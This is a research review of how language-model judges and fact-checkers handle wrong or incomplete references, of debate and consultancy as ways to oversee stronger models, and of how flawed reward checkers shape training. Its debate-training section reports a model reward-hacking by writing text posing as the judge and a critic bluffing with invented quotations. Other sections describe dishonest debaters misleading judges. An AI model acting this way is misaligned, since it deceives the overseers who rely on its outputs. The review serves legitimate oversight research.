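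Altering the evidence can do more damage than deleting it. Radhika Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave small models articles by professional fact-checkers with the verdicts removed. Llama 3.1 8B correctly called 80% of the false English claims refuted. That fell to 56% when Shah deleted 40% of the most relevant sentences, and to 22% when Shah changed details in the same share of sentences. The score covers only claims that the fact-checkers had refuted, so it doesn't show how the model would treat true claims. But the result fits with those of Ahmed and colleagues, because a small model dropped correct verdicts when given relevant-looking text that contradicted them.

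### Why the results differ

The experiments gave models different jobs and measured success differently.

| | Swapped keys | Incomplete record | Outdated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's job | Grade an answer against a key | Check whether a cited document still applied | Answer a question |
| What is wrong with the reference | It gives a false answer | It omits a replacement | It gives advice that no longer applies |
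| Evidence against the reference | Stored knowledge | The two documents in the prompt | Stored knowledge |
| What the researchers count as success | Following the reference | Departing from it | Departing from it |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the comparison is limited to OpenAI's newer models. GPT-5 followed the wrong science keys 95% of the time, and GPT-5.5 gave up 89% of its correct medical answers. GPT-5.5 also caught only 9 errors with the damaged record, compared with 23 from the texts alone. The strongest evidence that models overrule their references came from a much older judge, GPT-4o. But newer models don't always obey their references. GPT-5.5 kept three quarters of its correct legal answers, so something besides the model's age must matter too. The following explanations are hypotheses, because no experiment has varied all the factors involved on the same questions.

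Checkers may give a reference more weight when it looks official. The most direct evidence is the record experiment. When Shah and colleagues relabelled the same "in force" entry as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini's catches rose from 1 to 18 and GPT-5.5's from 9 to 24. They also cite *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), in which models trusted misleading legal texts that looked authoritative, and larger models seemed more susceptible. The prompt for producing those texts was to change dates, jurisdictions and the relations between rules so that a reader would reach the wrong conclusion without the text stating it. However, an answer key is about as official as a reference can be, and GPT-4o still did not accept most of the false answers that matched it. The "most current" label also had no clear effect on Llama.

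The size of the conflict probably matters too. GPT-4o followed plausible wrong keys much more often than random ones, and in ClashEval it accepted a moderately wrong drug dose but rejected an absurd one. Neither an outdated guideline nor an "in force" entry looks absurd, because the guideline was once the best advice available and the entry is correct for most documents.

A related factor is the model's confidence in its own answer. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' tests, all twelve models scored near 100% on medical reversals that were years old, but the weakest scored only 61% on recent ones. A model may have learned the new advice well enough to give it when asked, but not well enough to keep it when a document contradicts it. This could explain why the same kind of passage overturned many more of GPT-5.5's medical answers than its legal ones, although the legal sample was small.

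Instructions also affect whether models follow a reference, but they don't fully control it. Telling small models to follow the document roughly doubled the number of poisoned medical answers. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to grade "based ONLY on the given gold target and the question", the drop on science questions shrank from 49 points to 34. The standard grading prompt may have contributed to the original drop, because it allows a hedged answer only if "the response contains no incorrect information or contradictions". A judge could take that as permission to reject an answer that matches the key but is false.

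A direct test would use one set of facts and independently vary the label on the reference, the plausibility of the error and the instruction. It would also record how confident each model was beforehand. It should include the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which none of these experiments covers.

### When obedience is a failure

Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge departs from a wrong key, because grading against a key means comparing an answer with that key, whatever the judge believes. Deng and colleagues similarly penalize a checker that keeps a correct verdict after losing the evidence. Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, count it as a failure when a model follows an outdated document. By Lee and colleagues' standard, GPT-5 graded almost perfectly on the science questions with random wrong keys, but less than 5% of those grades were right when measured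 against the truth.

Strict obedience makes sense when somebody else is responsible for the key. A developer who compares ten models on a fixed test needs the judge to apply the same key to all of them. Obedience also protects the developer when the key is newer than the judge's training data. A key that correctly names Enrique Lores as the chief executive of PayPal contradicts what a judge trained before March 2026 learned, so that judge can't distinguish it from a wrong key.

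*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a judge that first answers the question itself, then uses that answer as the reference. This made the judge better at spotting other models' mistakes when its own answer was right, but when its answer was wrong, it judged worse and could penalise correct answers.

Ahmed and colleagues' standard fits when somebody will act on the answer. A patient who asks about treatment after a heart attack needs current advice, and outdated advice doesn't meet that need just because it matches the retrieved guideline. The same applies when a developer uses a checker to decide which claims to publish. The exception is a question about the text itself, such as what a 2015 guideline recommended.

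The two standards conflict mainly because one verdict has to serve two purposes. A judge could instead report whether the answer matches the reference and, separately, whether it has reason to doubt the reference. The developer could then compute the score from the first report and send the doubtful cases to a person, as Audit-then-Score does with disputed labels. The grading prompt in Lee and colleagues' main test allowed only a single-letter reply, so a judge that spotted a wrong key could report it only by changing the grade.

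The experiment with the conflict code shows that adding a second report won't work equally well for every judge. Gemini flagged more than half of the missing entries as conflicts, while Claude never used the code. A developer can test a particular judge by deleting some correct entries from a record, or changing some answers in a key, and counting how many of these planted errors the judge reports.

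## Does argument help a judge who lacks the facts?

A judge with no answer key or record to consult has to rely on what the models say, and how much that helps depends on why the judge can't answer the question alone. A judge deciding whether a lease allows dogs may simply not have seen the lease, in which case the models only have to show the judge the right clause. But a judge may have every page of a proof in number theory and still be unable to tell whether it is valid. The models then have to reduce the question to one the judge can answer.

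### Judges who haven't seen the text

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for one right and one wrong answer to each question and backed each argument with up to three short extracts. The judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. They did best when they saw the extracts without the arguments, and worst when they saw neither.

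The writers in that experiment never answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges now had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the extracts alone, 72.8% when arguments were added, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

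One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship that had trapped some humans. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry that damaged passengers would displease its masters, and argued that this is typical of bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but the writer defending the right answer couldn't prove that with an extract, because an extract only shows what a text contains.

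In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues let judges see none of the story except short extracts that debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. In almost all the debates, the judge started close to undecided. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, where a single debater argued for an answer that was right half the time.

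The judges' mistakes suggest that if debaters and consultants were more skilled, judges would be right more often in debates and less often in consultancy. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from a consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do more effectively.

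Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using the one a model rated most persuasive.

| Judge | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
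| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debaters defending the right answer gained more from being persuasive, probably because the story contained more they could quote. Consultants defending the wrong answer also became more convincing, and they had no opponent to challenge them.

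Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. The judges' confidence did help predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues excluded judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

### What verified quotations do

A program checked every quotation in that experiment against the story and told the judge which ones matched. To see how much this mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates with only quotations, with only arguments, and with both. Model judges did best with only quotations and worst with only arguments. Adding any free text helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with human judges, who did best with extracts and no arguments.

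Without the check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to tell. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

If debate helps a judge mainly by supplying quotations, a judge who can read the whole text should do better still. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this on three sets of questions about articles that were hidden from the judge during debates. Every judge model tested was more accurate with the article than with a debate about it. Debate is therefore most useful for searching a text too long for the judge to read.

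Unlike most references, the stories also can't be wrong, because they are fiction and whatever is in the text about the alien ship is true. If a debater quotes a news page, the same program can only confirm that the page contains those words, so a quotation from an old page naming Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive would pass. The opponent could quote a newer page, but the judge would then have to choose between two genuine quotations, the same problem that live search poses.

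### Judges who can see everything

Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in six of their nine sets of questions. The subjects included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

The gains over a judge working alone were small. On the text-only questions, debate significantly helped GPT-3.5, but its effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate than without one, perhaps because it couldn't follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself that had no extra information. Three rounds of debate helped no more than one.

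The models in that study are now two generations old or more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with newer models, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. In a debate, a second copy of that model acts as critic and may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, in a consultancy, the same proposer defends the same solution with no critic.

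Their score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The last two columns of the table show how many of the judge's correct verdicts, as a share, came from checking the solution itself instead of repeating what the others had written.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
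|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The gains in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

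Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection.

Arithmetic explains the first part. Suppose the judge and the critic are each right about 80% of solutions. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so adopting the critic's view doesn't make the judge more accurate on average. If the critic is right about 90%, and the two make their mistakes independently, the critic is right in 69% of their disagreements. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as accurate as the judge.

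The second part matters because some objections are much easier to check than the original question. For example, a critic may name an input on which a program gives the wrong output, and a judge that couldn't have written the program can often still trace what it does with that input. The gpt-oss judge rarely tried to. It checked far less often after a critic's objection, which it treated as one opinion to summarise alongside the proposer's.

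The same two pairings failed both parts of the condition, so the experiment can't show whether either part would be enough alone. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, which could explain the result without any effect from the critics. Elasky and colleagues accept that five pairings can support a hypothesis but can't establish a law.

In the three pairings where debate worked, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's own. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without a judge. The judge is worth having if the critic might lie, but the critics in this experiment could say what they believed and gained nothing by persuading anyone, so they had no reason to lie.

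In those three pairings, critics cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 points and barely changed the share of correct solutions that judges rejected, which is encouraging for a developer worried about false rejections. Rebuttals after the critic's first message made no measurable difference, so a single critique gets the same result at lower cost. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't help as much as adding a critic.

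Some questions are so hard that the judge can't check even a specific objection. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weak judges on expert-level questions that two stronger models had answered differently, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. With a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the models instead tried to find exactly where they disagreed, and could change their answers, the figure rose to 62.1%.

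The judge may contribute little to the improvement. If the two models come to agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, and Jiang and colleagues prove that accuracy then depends mainly on the models. They also assume the models are honest. Their method could therefore work well for getting an answer from two honest experts, but it would offer little protection if both made the same error or one had learned to mislead the other.

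### People with beliefs of their own

Unlike the judges of the science fiction stories, people usually already have an opinion on a disputed question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o argued for and against each claim and could cite relevant sources.

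Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, but accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. People with mainstream views still made mistakes about particular claims. For example, someone who believes that masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among judges with mainstream views, at about 15 points. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The advantage differed between the groups because consultancy made mainstream judges 7 points less accurate and sceptical judges 5 points more accurate.

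In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew. One question, about supersonic aircraft, asked whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported early research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

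A score of 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers, since guessing would get 50%. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With a group that small, the true rate after a debate could be from about 47% to 67%, so these judges may have done no better than chance.

The low starting point also makes the gain look more impressive. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the judges held a false belief about the general subject, and the wrong answers were written to fit those beliefs. If the debate had only made the judges unsure and they had all guessed, accuracy would have risen from 41% to 50%, which is more than half of the observed gain. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. After the arguments, the two groups were 9 points apart, which could be chance with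 so few people.

Debate may still have taught people something, and other results in the study agree with the main one. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several judges and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question with each other after the debate did not improve accuracy. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, so some of the answers they counted as right could be wrong.

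Model judges began with much higher scores:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, but most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly. Debate could still lead them to wrong answers, as it seems to have done with Gemma. The paper's title is therefore broader than its evidence. The table shows how debate affects a well-informed model, but provides little evidence about a model that lacks the facts.

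In another version, the researchers told the model judges to hold a true or false belief about the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other three large models barely changed. But a model that answers wrongly because it was told to believe something false still has the right answer in its stored knowledge, so it doesn't lack the facts as the human judges did.

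### What to compare debate with

Nearly all these studies report that debate beats consultancy, but researchers disagree about what that proves. In the usual version of consultancy, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that the comparison shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues also call consultancy a weak baseline.

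The sessions in the COVID-19 study show how much depends on the assignment. Sorting them by whether the consultant was right gives these results:

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the true answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for the false answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

A consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time would have left judges more accurate than a debate did. Most chatbots are right more often than that on most subjects. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a model that chooses its own answer tends to be wrong on the harder questions, where judges are also easier to mislead.

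Michael and colleagues had two reasons for making the consultant wrong half the time. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training could produce a model that is merely convincing. The consultancy represents the worst case of that training. Equal odds also make it comparable with a debate between two answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy too. That person needs to know what happens when the model is wrong, and the results in the second row of the table are discouraging.

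Letting the consultant choose its own answer makes the comparison more realistic. When Kenton and colleagues did this, the consultant chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. They were much better at noticing a wrong choice in a debate, where another model argued against it, but they also rejected more of the right choices. Debate was often no more accurate overall, and which procedure did better depended on the task and the judge.

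Accuracy alone can be misleading here, however. A judge who accepts whatever the model says would score 84% on those questions without overseeing anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much a procedure rewards a model for telling the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

*p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, and *p*(false) is the probability when it argues for a falsehood. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate scored highest. Consultancy scored below a judge who had heard no argument, which suggests that questioning a consultant made this judge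 easier to manipulate.

Debate should be compared with what the developer would otherwise do. A developer choosing between debate and an unaided judge should compare those two, and include a judge with the full text if that is an option. If the developer would otherwise accept the model's claims unchecked, a judge who hears a debate has to be more accurate than the model itself, which is much harder.

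In the best result for human judges, they were right 88% of the time. If they did equally well whichever side was true, and an opponent disputed all 100 of a model's claims, 98 of them true, the judges would reject about 12 true claims and catch fewer than two false ones. About 87% of their rejections would be mistaken, whereas accepting every claim would produce only two errors. Even at 94%, the accuracy of the confident judgements in that study, about three quarters of the rejections would be mistaken. Judges who knew the model's record could demand stronger evidence before rejecting a claim, but in the experiments judges were told to expect each answer to be right about half the time.

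### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and an experiment with models that are already trained can't show how they would behave after being rewarded for winning debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which solved 67% of the test problems on its own and stayed fixed during training.

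The model writes a solution, and in the debate version it also plays a critic who attacks solutions. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solution's author receives a reward equal to *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model for correct answers directly.

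Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. It had learned to win votes without solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. It wrote comments posing as the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of its answers included them. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

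With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, two points higher than without one, and stayed close to that level for much longer. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability may matter more than the small gain, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't know when to stop training.

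These benefits depended on limiting the length of the critic's replies. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long replies. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for defeating them.

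When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic began bluffing. It invented quotations from solutions that the judge could have looked up. Letting the author reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable and raised the model's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the ordinary judge and no reply.

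In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic and kept the solutions fixed. The critic learned to label solutions right or wrong accurately, but when it was trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too resistant to persuasion or that its votes were too noisy to learn from. This fits the second part of the condition proposed by Elasky and colleagues, because even an accurate critic can do little to help a judge that won't check its claims.

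## What a model learns from a checker that knows less

In April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at Berkeley that behaviour cloning, a common way of training chatbots, teaches them to make things up. In behaviour cloning, people write good answers to sample questions and the model learns to imitate them. The Decoder gives the example of a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The person writing the answer puts "Solo". If the model has never come across the film, it mainly learns to give a name when it doesn't know one.

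A labeller makes the opposite mistake by writing "I don't know" when the model has the answer, which teaches the model to withhold it. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, had made both points in a 2021 post, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A demonstrator with more information than the model makes it overconfident, and one with less makes it underconfident. Labellers can't easily avoid either mistake, because they don't know what information the model has.

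Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward, a score that makes similar answers more or less likely in future. If invented answers score low enough, the model can learn to answer when it knows and hold back otherwise. But someone still has to check which answers are correct, and if the checker relies on a reference with gaps, the model can again learn to withhold what it knows.

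### When a true claim doesn't pay

Suppose a model earns +1 for each claim that the reference supports, −1 for each claim that it doesn't support, and 0 for leaving a claim out. The model is right about a certain kind of claim with probability *p*, and the reference covers a share *c* of such truths. Assume for now that the reference never supports a falsehood. A claim then earns +1 with probability *pc* and −1 otherwise:

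expected reward = *pc* − (1 − *pc*) = 2*pc* − 1

A model does better by stating a claim than by saying nothing only if *pc* is greater than one half, where *p* is the chance that the model is right and *c* is the share of such truths that the reference covers. If the model is right 95% of the time, the reference must cover at least 53% of them. If it is right 70% of the time, the reference must cover 71%. When the reference covers less than half, even a model that is never wrong does better by saying nothing.

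*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) checked claims from biographies against both web search results and the person's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. If web support is a rough stand-in for truth, this suggests that coverage can be as low as *c* = 0.4. At that level, a model that is always right would lose an average of 0.2 points per claim.

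Such a model might still write biographies, because the condition applies separately to each kind of claim the model can tell apart. It might keep dates of birth, which Wikipedia usually has, and drop details of someone's early jobs. Its answers would look accurate, and a developer who scored them against the same reference wouldn't notice what was missing.

Changing the penalty only moves the threshold. If an unsupported claim loses *k* points instead of one, stating a claim raises the model's expected score when *pc* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 75% for a penalty of three. With no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. Any penalty that discourages invented claims also discourages true claims that the reference lacks, because the checker marks both as unsupported.

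References also support some falsehoods. If the reference supports a share *f* of the model's false claims, the condition becomes *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f* > ½. In the earlier town library example, where the model wrote 1937 and the reference gave 1973, answering 1937 loses a point every time and answering 1973 earns one, whatever the model's confidence. The model therefore learns to state the reference's error, whereas it would learn to leave the date out if the reference didn't include one. An encyclopedia page that still names Nicolás Maduro as Venezuela's president has the same effect.

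### Why random errors do less harm

Many training methods have the model write several answers to the same question and reward each one for how far its score exceeds the group's average. A checker with a false rejection rate *FR* accepts true answers with probability 1 − *FR*, and one with a false acceptance rate *FA* accepts false answers with probability *FA*. On average, then, the scores of true and false answers differ by

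*J* = 1 − *FA* − *FR*

Random mistakes by the checker multiply the training signal by *J*, the share of true answers it accepts minus the share of false ones it accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) derive this in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The factor is exact when rewards are measured from the group's average, and methods that also divide by the spread of the scores add another factor. A perfect checker has a *J* of 1. A checker that rejects 10% of true answers and accepts 20% of false ones has a *J* of 0.7, so the model still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. The model learns nothing if *J* is 0 and learns to give wrong answers if *J* is negative.

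The type of error a checker makes can matter as well as *J*. In one set of programming experiments in the survey, by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 with correct verdicts. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

In further experiments published in April, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests that check whether a program works. To imitate a faulty checker, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. They then scored the model on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

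Without errors, the model scored 0.890 out of 1. It lost less than 0.01 when the researchers reversed up to 20% of the groups, about 0.014 at 25% and 0.020 at 30%. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially. These estimates are uncertain, and at 20% the true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018. Still, reversing 20% of the groups gives a *J* of 0.6, and the model scored nearly as well with that weaker signal.

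Plesner and colleagues drew new checker errors every time a problem came up. A correct program that failed the check once would probably pass the next time, so the mistakes averaged out. They state that their experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots."

A reference's gaps are persistent. If Wikipedia lacks a fact today, a checker that uses the same copy will reject the fact throughout training. Suppose a reference is right on 80% of the facts in question, silent on 15% and wrong on 5%, and the checker reads it perfectly:

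| The reference is | Share of facts | True claims rejected | Usual false claim accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Silent | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong | 5% | 100% | 100% | −1 |
| Average | 100% | 20% | 5% | 0.75 |

The model would learn at full speed about most facts, learn nothing about which claims are true where the reference is silent, and learn the wrong answer for the last 5%. More training wouldn't help, because the checker would give the same verdicts each time. A developer who measured only the average would wrongly expect the model to learn at three quarters of the normal speed.

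*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied what happens when a checker consistently misjudges outputs with a certain property. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker accepted any answer to an arithmetic task that contained the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. A checker that rejected everything in one domain stopped the model from improving beyond a certain point. In another case, the model began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

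Errors in a reference are usually harder to exploit than a magic word, since no single trick makes every false claim pass. An experiment by Zhu and Kang, also in the survey, is a closer parallel to a faulty reference. They replaced correct answers in a mathematics key with the model's own mistakes, which lowered the model's score by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and 9.8 points when all of it was. A method for correcting the training signal failed even when given the true error rates, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question, and only rechecking the answers helped. An encyclopedia that repeats mistakes the model already makes could well have a similar effect.

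Some false rejections are easy to fix. An audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected over differences in language, notation or format. TinyV uses a small model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Rechecking helps when an answer is written as 0.5 instead of 1/2, but it can't confirm a true claim that no available document mentions.

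### Rewards for factual accuracy

Developers who train models to write accurate long answers often use precision, the share of claims that are supported, as measured by FActScore or VeriScore. A model can raise its precision by saying less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty without a mistake, though both answers have perfect precision. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate its own most precise answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

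They then designed a reward with three parts. If an answer makes *T* claims and web search results support *F* of them, it earns

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ*·*R*

where *R* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The first part measures precision and slightly favours longer answers, since one supported claim out of one earns 0.5 and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. The second rewards detail, and the third is a check on relevance and quality.

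| Rewarded during training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | How often a judge preferred the trained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

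Rewarding detail as well as precision raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the judge rated these answers lowest. When asked in an early run who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely stopped this, and the main version of the method gives detail no weight.

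None of the three parts helps with true claims that the search doesn't find. Under the precision term alone, adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of support, *pc*, exceeds the answer's current score, *F*/(*T* + 1). That threshold is easy to meet when the answer scores 0.45, but at 0.9, a model that is right 95% of the time needs a reference that covers about 95% of true claims of that kind. The threshold therefore rises as the model improves, and a very accurate model has the most to gain from leaving out claims the search might miss.

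Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, changed how the checker treats claims the reference doesn't cover. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward gives an answer 1 point if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 if anything does. A claim that the documents neither support nor contradict doesn't lower the score, whether it is true or invented.

An empty answer would also earn the full point under this rule, but a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour discourages that. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model gave short, uninformative answers. At the settings they chose, the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while correct answers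 fell only from about 20% to 18%. The model declined the other 55% of the questions.

This looks like the behaviour Schulman wanted, but the training set left out many of the hardest cases. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded questions for which they had fewer than three documents, and evidence is probably missing most often on those topics. The rule is also harsh when a document is outdated or wrong, because one contradiction cancels the reward for the whole answer. If each of 20 true claims has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly contradicted, about a third of entirely correct answers get no reward.

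Knowledge-Level Consistency training starts from what the model already knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a checklist for each question in four steps:

1. The original model answers the question eight times.
2. Another model splits the answers into claims.
3. A checker compares each claim with a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025.
4. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become the checklist.

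During training, the model's reward rises when its answer covers the checklist and falls when it contradicts it. A second reward comes from a small model trained on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true. With the second reward alone, Qwen2.5 14B became very cautious. On questions based on Wikipedia pages, its precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but its recall, a measure of how many supported facts it gave, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. The researchers' preferred combination gave a precision of 0.552 and a recall of 0.681.

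The checklist directly addresses the loss of detail by rewarding the model for stating facts it might otherwise drop. But a fact gets onto the list only if the original model can state it and Wikipedia supports it. The model therefore earns no checklist reward for true facts missing from Wikipedia, and is rewarded for errors it shares with Wikipedia. Li and colleagues concede that the method could reinforce the original model's mistakes, though they expect the Wikipedia check to reduce this.

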